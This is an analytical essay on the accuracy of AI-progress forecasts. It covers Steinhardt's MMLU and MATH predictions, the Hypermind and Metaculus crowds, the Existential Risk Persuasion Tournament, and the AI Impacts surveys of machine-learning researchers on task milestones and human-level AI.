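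| Hypermind's median, July 2022 | 72.5% | 64.1% |
| Steinhardt's median | 82% | 73% |
| Metaculus' median, July 2022 | About 83% | 74% |
| Result, June 2023 | 86.4% | 69.6% |

The results fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MMLU and the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH, based on interpolating between the percentiles he published. For example, the MMLU result of 86.4% is a little under two-thirds of the way from his median of 82% to his 75th percentile of 89%.

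In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, he ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself because it was a bit more optimistic on both questions and his larger error was on MMLU, where he had been too pessimistic. The medians alone don't show who did better, since each forecaster missed one result by 3.4 points and the other by 4.4. This assumes that the 83% for Metaculus on MMLU, which comes from a reader's comment, is right.

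Metaculus also displays a later MMLU median of 86.6%, which almost exactly matches the result, but forecasters had probably seen GPT-4's score by then. The later MATH median, 76.3%, is further from the result than the crowd's July 2022 forecast was.

Hypermind did worst overall because of MMLU, where the result was far outside its distribution. Its forecasts closed on 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt's post, so participants could have used his reasoning. He had pointed out that Hypermind's median of 72.5% seemed too low, since combining Chinchilla and Minerva would already give 74.2%.

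On MATH, however, Steinhardt thought Hypermind's forecast was better than his own. Its July median was 5.5 points too low, a larger error than his, but its distribution was narrower and still included the result.

Hypermind's success was partly due to the disqualification. Its medians were 9 to 11 points below the other two on both questions, and this caution helped on MATH because the 78.2% didn't count. Had that score counted, Hypermind's July median would have been 14 points too low and Steinhardt's 5 points too low, with the result at about his 64th percentile. Steinhardt had acknowledged that it was awkward to be both forecaster and judge, but his ruling affected his own score much less than Hypermind's.

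The MMLU ranking also depended on a single release, GPT-4. Without it, the record in mid-March 2023 would have been Flan-PaLM's 75.2%, if the rules allowed that result. That is 2.7 points above Hypermind's median and 6.8 below Steinhardt's. Other laboratories would still have had over three months to raise the record, but Hypermind might well have ranked first.

### Whether the reasons were right

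To check whether his MATH forecast had been right by luck, Steinhardt went back to his list of possible gains and estimated how much each had contributed.

| Source of gain on MATH | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Better choice among attempts | 8 points easily, up to 25 | None that counted |
| More mathematical training | About 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step solutions | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
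| Better-trained base model | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| Larger model | A couple, not certain to happen | 5 |
| More general training data | Not considered | 2 |

The verifier had added about 10 points, in line with his expectation for a better choice among attempts, but only to the disqualified score.

Steinhardt identified two oversights. He had estimated the benefit of a larger model without accounting for the extra text that larger models are usually trained on. He had also assumed that each new system would be at least as good as Minerva in every respect, but OpenAI trained its system on about 3 billion tokens (word fragments) of specialised mathematical material, compared with Minerva's 26 billion. The smaller amount may have hurt performance less than the difference suggests, because OpenAI had selected its material more carefully and GPT-4 may already have seen a lot of mathematics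 in its general training.

The audit is mostly guesswork. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the details of its training data, so nobody outside the company could check the estimates for a larger model, better training or more text. Steinhardt based the largest estimate, 8 points for better step-by-step solutions, on a result from another model. Lightman and colleagues had trained GPT-4 on its own correct solutions to practice problems before the test, but only to make the layout consistent. A similar technique had raised the other model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82%, and Steinhardt assumed the same gain for GPT-4. His figures add up to 18 points, but the record rose by 19.3.

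They do show that his list covered the main possibilities, and that he underestimated how many of them would happen within a year. Afterwards, he reminded himself to leave more room for improvements he hadn't thought of, including training tricks that companies don't report.

On MMLU, he correctly expected general improvements in language models to matter most. He also listed step-by-step reasoning and looking up facts as possible sources of gains, but GPT-4 scored 86.4% without either, so scaling up contributed more than he had predicted.

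Extending the old trend without a slowdown would have been more accurate than his detailed analysis. At 1.2 points a month, Chinchilla's 67.5% would have risen to 85.5% after 15 months, less than a point from the actual result. On MATH, the same straight-line method overshot by more than 15 points. A forecaster in July 2022 had no obvious way of knowing which trend would hold.

### What two questions can show

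Steinhardt called his own forecasts and those of Metaculus well calibrated, but noted that he had only two results. Both fell inside his 90% intervals. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would achieve this 81% of the time, and an overconfident one whose "90%" intervals contain only 70% of results would achieve it 49% of the time. Two successes are therefore only weak evidence of good calibration. The questions were also far from independent, because GPT-4 set the record on one and was the basis for the record on the other.

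The evidence against Hypermind is stronger. Over two years, the result fell outside a 90% interval for three of its four forecasts for MMLU and MATH. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 270 tries. They are not independent, so the true figure is less extreme, but it is still hard to attribute the record to bad luck. Later forecasting rounds, such as the one in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, cover more kinds of benchmark.

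Readers of Steinhardt's 2023 post suggested other explanations for Hypermind's result. One asked whether the crowd's figure still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. This can't have been a large problem on MATH, where the median for June 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1% since the first contest. It is harder to rule out on MMLU, where old forecasts would not have stood out as clearly from new ones.

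Anchoring on the displayed record would also fit Hypermind's medians, which were the closest of the three to that record on both questions. But participants who were cautious or spent little time on the questions would have produced the same pattern.

The participant who suggested anchoring had also left the MMLU question unanswered, because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did and thought it would be wrong to use it. Another reader objected that a prediction market should welcome inside information because it makes the forecasts more accurate. A third replied that people who learn a company's secrets in confidence have a duty to the company not to trade on them. One abstention would hardly have moved the crowd's median, but it does mean that the forecasts reflected what people could work out from public information when some people already knew the answer.

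Readers also disagreed about whether a score obtained with a calculator would count. A paper from August 2023, too late for the June deadline, raised the issue by reporting 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. The co-creator of MATH who had ruled out calculators pointed to a comment he had left on a related Metaculus question in early 2022. Another reader found nothing about calculators in the text of the question. In 2022, Steinhardt had treated a calculator as a legitimate way to improve on Minerva, and he thought there was about an even chance that someone would try it if an industry laboratory published a paper focused on mathematics that year. Forecasters who interpreted the rule differently were in effect predicting different quantities, and the gap between 69.6% and 84.3% suggests how much this could matter.

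In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd also forecast MATH scores for the following two years, with medians of 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The 2024 median was either slightly too high or about 8 points too low, depending on which Gemini score counts. The 2025 median was probably too low by about 7 points or more, but the Hypermind forecast for the same date, made before Minerva, was too low by more than 40 points.

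## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Steinhardt's contests left open whether specialists forecast AI better than talented forecasters do. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), both groups answered the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on mostly short-range political and economic questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other threats. The organisers mainly wanted estimates of the risk of catastrophe and human extinction by 2100, but they also asked about the next few years, including AI scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY.

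### How the tournament worked

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts swap the two numbers. Far fewer people answered any one AI question. On the two questions about general AI that Hadshar analyses, about 30 superforecasters took part, but only five AI specialists answered one question and nine the other. If similar numbers of people answered the benchmark questions, a single specialist could noticeably move the experts' median.

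According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of argument, and then everyone submitted a new individual forecast. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

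The organisers wanted to pay for accuracy, which is simple for a question about 2024 but not for one about 2100. For the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes as challenging top forecasters to predict each other's judgments. Participants who gave a probability of extinction also estimated what other participants would say, and earned more for coming close. The hope is that careful people tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the right one. The method fails if participants expect each other to make the same mistake.

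The tournament also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so that participants would not profit from talking teammates into worse ones.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was meant to combine experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill to produce good shared estimates. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

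Some participants blamed the format. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled being on a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took so long (more than a week) that they had forgotten the details of the question. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls.

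The experts may not have been representative of their fields. According to the same page, about 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter there also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed were therefore unusually willing to spend weeks arguing about existential risk, and they may have expected faster AI progress than a typical researcher did.

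### Turning a forecast score into a probability

Three years later, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 in the report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The report's summary of the AI questions gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The probability of any exact test score is close to zero, so a figure such as 21.4% must cover a range, most naturally the actual score or anything higher.

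Suppose a forecaster enters 60%, 78% and 92% as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a forecast for MATH, and the result is 88%. Half the probability is above 78% and a twentieth is above 92%. The result is ten-fourteenths of the way from 78% to 92%, so if the probability falls steadily between those points, the share above 88% is

$$50\% - \frac{10}{14} \times 45\% \approx 18\%.$$

The three percentiles don't fully determine the answer. A bell curve with the same median and 95th percentile would put 12% of the probability above 88%. Small differences between such figures may therefore come from how the scorer drew the curve, but a twofold difference between two groups on the same question is harder to explain that way.

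### The AI results

The multiple-choice questions in QuALITY are about passages several thousand words long, and are written so that readers who only skim will often get them wrong. For the fourth question in the table, forecasters predicted the year an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. Systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. This was earlier than expected, so the relevant figure is the probability forecasters gave to a gold medal by then.

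| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, but on every question the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

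The experts' errors on the three benchmarks were mild. The QuALITY result was at about the 57th percentile of their forecast, the MATH result at about the 79th, and the MMLU result at about the 75th. The superforecasters' errors were larger, with the three results at about the 80th, 91st and 93rd percentiles, but all three were still inside a 90% interval. The Hypermind crowd's 90% intervals for June 2022 had missed the results on both MATH and MMLU.

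All three results were above the median forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts were biased low. Fisher's method, which is a standard way to combine several such probabilities into one, gives a rough test of this. If the benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would be as surprised by high results as the superforecasters were about 4% of the time, and as surprised as the experts were about 28% of the time. The benchmarks are not independent, so the 4% is only moderate evidence that the superforecasters were biased. The experts' record is compatible with good calibration.

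The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise, and the forecasts of it were poor, but the question shouldn't count equally with the benchmarks in a measure of bias. A question about the year of an event resolves only when the event happens, so the first round of scoring could include this one only if a system had reached gold by mid-2025. If none had, forecasters who expected gold too early would not yet have been marked down. Without this question, the average probability rises to 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts.

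Participants in the tournament forecast benchmark scores for 2024 and 2030. In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt gives the AI experts' final median forecast for MATH in 2024 as 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%. His own median forecast for 2024, from around the same time, was 80.7%.

The right score to compare with those forecasts depends on the deadline and the eligibility rules. Google's Gemini results give 80.6% or 91.1% for June 2024, and Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% for the start of 2025. A score of 80.6% would have been almost exactly the experts' median, and 94.8% would have been close to their 95th percentile. The experts' reported 21.4% corresponds to a score of roughly 87% to 90%, depending on the shape of the curve. That range is closest to 91.1%, but the match is loose because the institute may have combined individual forecasts differently than Steinhardt did.

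The 2024 record on MMLU was at least 86.4%, the score OpenAI published for GPT-4 less than five months after the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October.

Steinhardt made his own assessment in August 2023, before any of the 2024 results were in. In place of the results, he used the latest Metaculus forecast, since its forecasters had an extra year of information. He looked up the probability they gave to the record exceeding each group's 95th percentile. If that percentile was well placed, the probability should be near 5%.

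| Chance, according to Metaculus, that the 2024 record would exceed the 95th percentile of | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | About 25% | 50% |
| XPT AI experts | About 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | Not given |

The experts did better in this comparison because their forecasts were centred higher, which more than made up for the smaller gap between their median and their 95th percentile. Steinhardt's 95th percentile for MATH was 97.5%, and he attributed its better performance to practice at calibration.

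He ranked the experts ahead of the superforecasters, and the 2025 scores support that ranking. Metaculus had given about even odds that the MMLU result would exceed the superforecasters' upper limit. Judging by their 7.2%, the result was probably just below that limit, so they narrowly avoided a clear failure.

### How the superforecasters missed Minerva

In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%. Google had announced Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, and the median date of the first-stage forecasts was in July. Most of the superforecasters had probably not heard of Minerva, because someone who knew that the record had just risen from 6.9% to 50.3% would be unlikely to give it only a 5% chance of rising another five points in two years.

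By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecast a great deal, and Steinhardt's comparison with Metaculus shows roughly how far. The Metaculus median for 2024 was higher than the experts' 80%, and Metaculus gave the record a 25% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' new 95th percentile, so that percentile must also have been above 80%. It was below the experts' 95%, because Metaculus gave the record a lower chance of getting that high. The superforecasters' 95th percentile had therefore risen by at least 25 points in about three months.

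Steinhardt thought the first-stage forecast showed that the superforecasters' intuitions about AI were poorly calibrated. He acknowledged that some of them might have run out of time, and that the experts might have done better only because they heard about Minerva before their forecasts were due.

Lack of attention seems to explain much of the first-stage error. Minerva was a few weeks old at most, and the tournament had 59 questions, on subjects from pandemics to carbon capture. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. A forecaster who still believed the record was 6.9% had no obvious reason to expect 55% by 2024. Even Samotsvety had put the chance of exceeding Minerva's score by 2026 at only about one in four. The superforecasters gave a slightly higher score by 2024 a 5% chance, which isn't obviously a worse forecast.

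Attention explains the final forecasts less well. By October, at least some participants were citing Minerva's score and the Hypermind crowd's failure to predict it, and one had written that this was "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The superforecasters had also spent weeks in the same teams as the experts, yet they gave the eventual MATH score less than half as much probability. Both groups could start from Minerva's 50.3%, so the remaining gap mostly reflects different judgements about how much further progress to expect.

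Participants changed their MATH forecasts substantially but remained divided over the risk of extinction. Minerva's published score contradicted their MATH forecasts, and nothing comparable happened on the long-run questions. On the date of advanced AI, according to Hadshar, the spread of the superforecasters' median estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread of the AI experts' estimates grew by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people could have caused the increase.

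### The rest of the 38 questions

The experts did better on AI, but they were not better forecasters overall. In their own fields, they were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve, and the difference was not statistically significant.

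Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A typical member of the public would rank at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

On climate technology, the forecasts were wrong in the opposite direction.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
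| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters' median for carbon capture was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts also made the larger error on hydrogen.

In both areas, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This helped them on AI, where progress was fast, and hurt them on climate technology, where it was slow. Specialists may generally expect fast progress in their own field, which could partly explain the experts' better AI forecasts. Two areas are too few to establish this tendency, but the results weaken the case that the AI experts did better because they understood AI better.

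### Why simple rules were hard to beat

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule.

Taking the median of many people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as expecting too little progress on MATH.

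The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about slowly changing quantities that followed their existing trends.

Suppose a contest asks about 20 unlikely events, each with a true probability of 2%. The chance that none of them happens is

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67.$$

In that case, a rule that assigns 0% to every event gets a perfect score, while a forecaster who correctly gives each event a 2% chance loses a little on each question. The rule therefore wins about two contests in three, although its probabilities are wrong. In the remaining third, at least one event happens, and the rule's log-score penalty is infinite. A few years without any of these events don't show which approach forecasts rare events better.

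Exam benchmarks in 2022 were very different from these questions. A no-change forecast for MMLU would have been 67.5%, the record Metaculus lists for June 2022, which is at least 19 points below the 2024 result. For MATH, it would have been 50.3%, at least 30 points too low. Since a record can't fall, a no-change forecast is the lowest sensible one. Anyone who expected some progress but was still too pessimistic therefore had a median closer to the result than the no-change forecast.

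Extending the trend would not have been reliable either. In mid-June 2022, the published record on MATH had been 6.9% for over a year, so the trend implied 6.9% in 2024. Two weeks later, a straight line through the launch score and Minerva's implied an impossible score of about 120% in June 2024. On MMLU, the earlier pace of 1.2 points a month would have taken the record to almost 100% by then, above the practical ceiling set by the faulty questions.

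Capping those lines at a plausible maximum would have produced quite good forecasts. But choosing the cap and deciding how soon progress will slow are the same judgements Steinhardt had to make for his own forecasts. Trend extrapolation scored well overall because its score is an average over 38 questions, most of them about subjects that change more slowly than AI benchmarks.

### Short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk

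One purpose of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero and not statistically significant, so the short-run scores are little help in choosing between the long-run forecasts.

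When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first results in 2023, it could only measure how well participants had predicted each other's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. By that measure, the more accurate forecasters gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Forecasters who were more accurate about real events did not show the same pattern. This is a reason for caution about reciprocal scoring, since predicting other people's opinions may be a different skill from predicting events.

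The lack of correlation may also arise because participants who disagreed about extinction mostly agreed about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A passage of the 2023 report, quoted by a commenter, describes surprisingly close agreement between the most and least worried participants on 45 shorter-run indicators. If two people give the same forecast for MMLU in 2024, the result can't show which of them is more likely to be right about 2100.

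## Expert surveys on exam-like tasks

Only a few AI specialists answered the tournament's questions on general AI. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has surveyed far more. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked researchers who had published machine-learning papers when AI would be able to do particular tasks and when it would outperform people at everything.

Two of the tasks are close to school or university exams. One is writing a high-school history essay that would get a high grade, and the other is matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. None of the 32 tasks in the 2016 and 2022 surveys or the 39 in the 2023 survey is a law or medical exam. The closest survey question is when machines could replace surgeons, which would take much more than passing a medical exam. Forecasts for the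 bar exam have to come from individuals' public predictions.

### The respondents

The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents and a response rate of 17%, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

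In 2023, AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six and offered each participant $50. Grace, Stewart and colleagues report 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working email addresses, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The fourth survey went out in December 2024, but its results did not appear until 2026. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies to 19,874 emails (10%) and analysed 1,580 of those replies, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

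Low response rates matter if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The surveys also miss many of the people closest to the newest systems. In 2023, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Employees of the leading AI companies are the most likely to know about unannounced results, but according to Portfolio they are probably under-represented in the 2024 sample too, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants.

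Respondents also spent a median of about 16 minutes on the 2023 survey, while most tournament participants spent dozens of hours on their forecasts. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave each person only a few of the tasks. In 2016, only 42 of the 352 respondents answered the question about the history essay, and 45 answered the one about the Putnam. In 2023, each task got around 250 answers.

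### How three answers become one year

The surveys ask about timing in two ways. Half the respondents estimate when there will be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI can do a task. The other half estimate the probability that AI will be able to do it within 10, 20 and 50 years (10, 25 and 50 in 2016). Each respondent therefore gives three points on a curve of probability against time.

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a flexible curve often used to model waiting times, to each respondent's three points. It then averages these curves into what its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls the aggregate forecast, and reports the year in which that forecast reaches 50%.

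Suppose three researchers think a task has even odds of becoming possible within 5, 10 and 60 years, and each expects the same chance of a breakthrough every year until it happens. The average probability that the task is still impossible after *t* years falls to one half when

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(2^{-t/5} + 2^{-t/10} + 2^{-t/60}\right) = \frac{1}{2},$$

which gives *t* ≈ 12. The middle answer was 10 years and the average answer was 25, so the method stays fairly close to the middle and doesn't let one very late date dominate. But nobody in the example believes in 12 years, and the same aggregate could come from a group that agreed on it.

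Experts who are asked how likely a milestone is by a given year imply later dates than those who are asked for the year by which it has a given chance of happening. The two questions should give the same curve, because they only sample different points on it. In 2016, experts who gave years put a 50% chance on a system being able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes by 2020, while those who gave probabilities put the same chance on 2026. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

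Published dates from the same survey can differ. The 2017 paper gives 2049 as the 50% year for a novel good enough to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. Scott Alexander's 2023 review of the surveys, *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives 2046. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey, compares its own results with a 2016 forecast of 2059.

### Predicted and actual dates

Besides the essay and the Putnam, four of the tasks resemble exam questions or coursework. Three involve answering questions: short factual ones, open-ended factual ones such as when home insurance covers a new roof, and ones with no settled answer, such as what causes the demographic transition. The fourth is to write short programs for simple jobs like sorting a list.

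The table gives two dates from the 2016 survey. The first combines the answers to both ways of asking, as the 2017 paper does. The second is Alexander's and appears to use only the answers of people who supplied a year. Alexander also decided when AI first did each task, with three judges helping on at least some tasks.

| Task | 2016 survey, combined | 2016 survey, Alexander's figure | 2022 survey, Alexander's figure | Done, according to Alexander |
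|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Short factual questions | 2023 | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Simple Python programs | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |

In the 2023 survey, the 50% years for all six tasks were 2033 or earlier, since none is among the tasks that Grace and colleagues list as more than ten years away. Among people who gave a year, the typical answer was about one year shorter than in 2022 for the essay and about three years shorter for the Putnam. Both changes could be noise, and the margin of error for the Putnam runs from five years longer to eleven years shorter.

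Alexander was impressed that the 2016 respondents had predicted the essay "exactly right", but this is true only of the 2023 date he used. The combined forecast of 2026 was three years too late. If AI Impacts split the 42 respondents evenly between the two versions, the 2023 date comes from only about 21 people.

A forecast of 2026 wouldn't be a bad miss either, because a 50% year is a median. If the combined curve for the essay had the same simple shape as those of the three invented researchers, it implied about a 40% chance that the task would be done within seven years. The result would then be at about the 40th percentile of the forecast.

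Across all 32 tasks, Alexander found no consistent bias in the 2016 forecasts: he counted six tasks that came earlier than predicted and six that came later or were overdue. The combined dates show more of a pattern. By those dates, six tasks were due by the start of 2023:

- beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds
- winning at poker
- folding laundry
- beating the best StarCraft players
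- sorting lists much longer than those in training
- beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice.

At the time of Alexander's assessment, AI had already done five of the six tasks in the table, though Alexander credited it with only poker and sorting. It had done four of the five well before the year by which the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance. The respondents expected too much from game-playing systems and robots and too little from systems that work with text.

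The Putnam forecast is harder to score. The Olympiad gold of July 2025 is relevant, but dozens of school students win gold each year, and the survey asks for a system as good as the very best undergraduates. Still, the two achievements seem unlikely to be 25 years apart, so the 2016 forecast of about 2050 now looks much too late and the 2022 forecast of 2027 far more reasonable. The 2016 forecast may be less wrong than it seems, because a curve with its midpoint 34 years away puts a fair amount of probability on early dates, including about a 17% chance of success by mid-2025 if it has the simple shape used above.

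### What counts as done

Unlike the benchmark contests, the surveys have no official rule for settling a question. The essay task requires an essay that "would receive high grades" and pass plagiarism detectors, but it doesn't specify who marks it, how many essays have to succeed or how much help the system may have. A detector that looks for copied passages would probably accept an original chatbot essay, while one designed to spot machine-written text might reject it. Even Alexander gives two dates, saying in his opening that AI started writing high-school essays "last year", meaning 2022, but putting 2023 in his table.

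His tables are inconsistent about two other tasks. According to one table, AI matched people at transcribing speech in 2022 and learned in 2021 to build a three-dimensional model of a scene from a video. The next table lists both as not yet done.

The question-answering tasks have a similar problem. The judges decided that ChatGPT had achieved the short factual question task in 2022, but the full description requires a system to find answers on the internet and give better ones than an expert with internet access. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when OpenAI released it, and it often invented facts. A strict judge would choose a later date, which would make the 2016 forecasts for these tasks look more accurate.

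What the surveys ask also differs from what Alexander scores. The 2023 survey counts a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. A demonstration shows that a task is feasible, though it may come well after the task became so, and the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the task is infeasible. Leading laboratories may not have cared enough about Angry Birds to spend a year on it, in which case the forecast could have been right even though nobody had built the system.

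Applying the definition strictly would move every "done" date in the table earlier, some by a year or more, while applying the task descriptions strictly would move some dates later. Because the forecasts are only a few years from the outcomes, these choices can decide whether a group's forecasts look too slow, too fast or accurate.

### The 2022 forecasts

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with almost the same wording, and the answers look much worse. Of the tasks that Alexander considered done by 2023, all nine had happened before the year the respondents gave. Eight had happened so early that the respondents had put the chance below 10%. (He describes them as outside the 90% interval, but the survey asks for the 10% and 90% years, so the range between them is an 80% interval.)

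The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The earliest 50% year for any task in 2022 was 2024, so any task done by 2023 was bound to count as early. The eight surprises are better evidence, because if each of the 32 tasks had just under a 10% chance of being done by 2023, we would expect only about three to be done.

AI had already done three of the nine tasks by the time of the survey. An AI system called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, and Alexander dates both the simple Python programs and the sorting of unfamiliar objects to 2021. AI Impacts had kept these questions to keep the surveys consistent. Respondents still expected poker to take until 2027 and the other two tasks until 2025. Some may not have known about the earlier results, and others may have assumed that a question about the future must mean something harder than what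 AI had already done.

ChatGPT is a cleaner test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges decided that it had done five more of the tasks, including all three kinds of question-answering. Respondents had expected these five to take between four and ten years. The 2023 survey counts a task as feasible if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year. By that definition the right answer was zero years, since a laboratory released such a system about three months later.

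Five of the nine results come from one product, so a single underestimate of language models could have caused all five errors. Alexander also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which respondents expected AI to do the tasks and the actual order.

He suspects that the good results of 2016 were partly luck. People with no detailed view of a task may give a number of years that sounds right for its difficulty, perhaps three for an easy task, five to ten for a moderate one and fifty for a very hard one, and give the same number whenever they are asked. If a moderate task was then achieved seven years after the 2016 survey, the same answer would look accurate in 2016 and far too long in 2022.

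The two surveys were six years apart, and the median change in the forecast dates was three years later. Every date would have moved six years later if respondents always gave the same number of years, and none would have moved if they had a fixed date in mind. The median change fits a mixture of the two, though it would also fit people who had learned that some tasks were harder than they seemed. The Putnam date moved 24 years earlier, so respondents didn't apply a fixed delay to every task.

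### Dates for human-level AI

The surveys are best known for their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about feasibility, not adoption, and respondents in the recent surveys are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. A second question asks when machines could take over every occupation, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour.

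| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | Not given | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, who recalculated the 2022 survey's forecast date for HLMI (originally 2059). The 2024 figures come from Portfolio.

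The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next 14 months. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in that interval. The change in sample doesn't seem to explain the shift, because respondents from the original two conferences answered much like the full group in 2023.

The forecasts for individual tasks moved much less. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% year moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for the other 11, with an average change of one year. Respondents evidently didn't derive their HLMI date from a list of tasks like the essay and the Putnam. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which recontacted people from the 2016 survey in 2019, found that the 50% year for HLMI had moved later, from 2062 to 2076, even though respondents now expected many of the individual tasks sooner.

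The wording of the question affects the forecasts more than any of these revisions. The date for full automation of labour is 56 years later than the date for HLMI in the 2024 survey and 69 years later in 2023, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents consider several specific ones, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may make the remaining obstacles more vivid. They may also think jobs involve more physical work than tasks do, or answer about adoption despite the instructions. Only the HLMI question tells them to assume that science continues undisturbed.

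Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for years or probabilities, even when the question is otherwise the same. In 2023, respondents asked for a year gave even odds of HLMI within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave answers that implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 falls between the two.

Forecasts also varied with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. By 2023, the gap between people educated in Asia and everyone else was 11 years.

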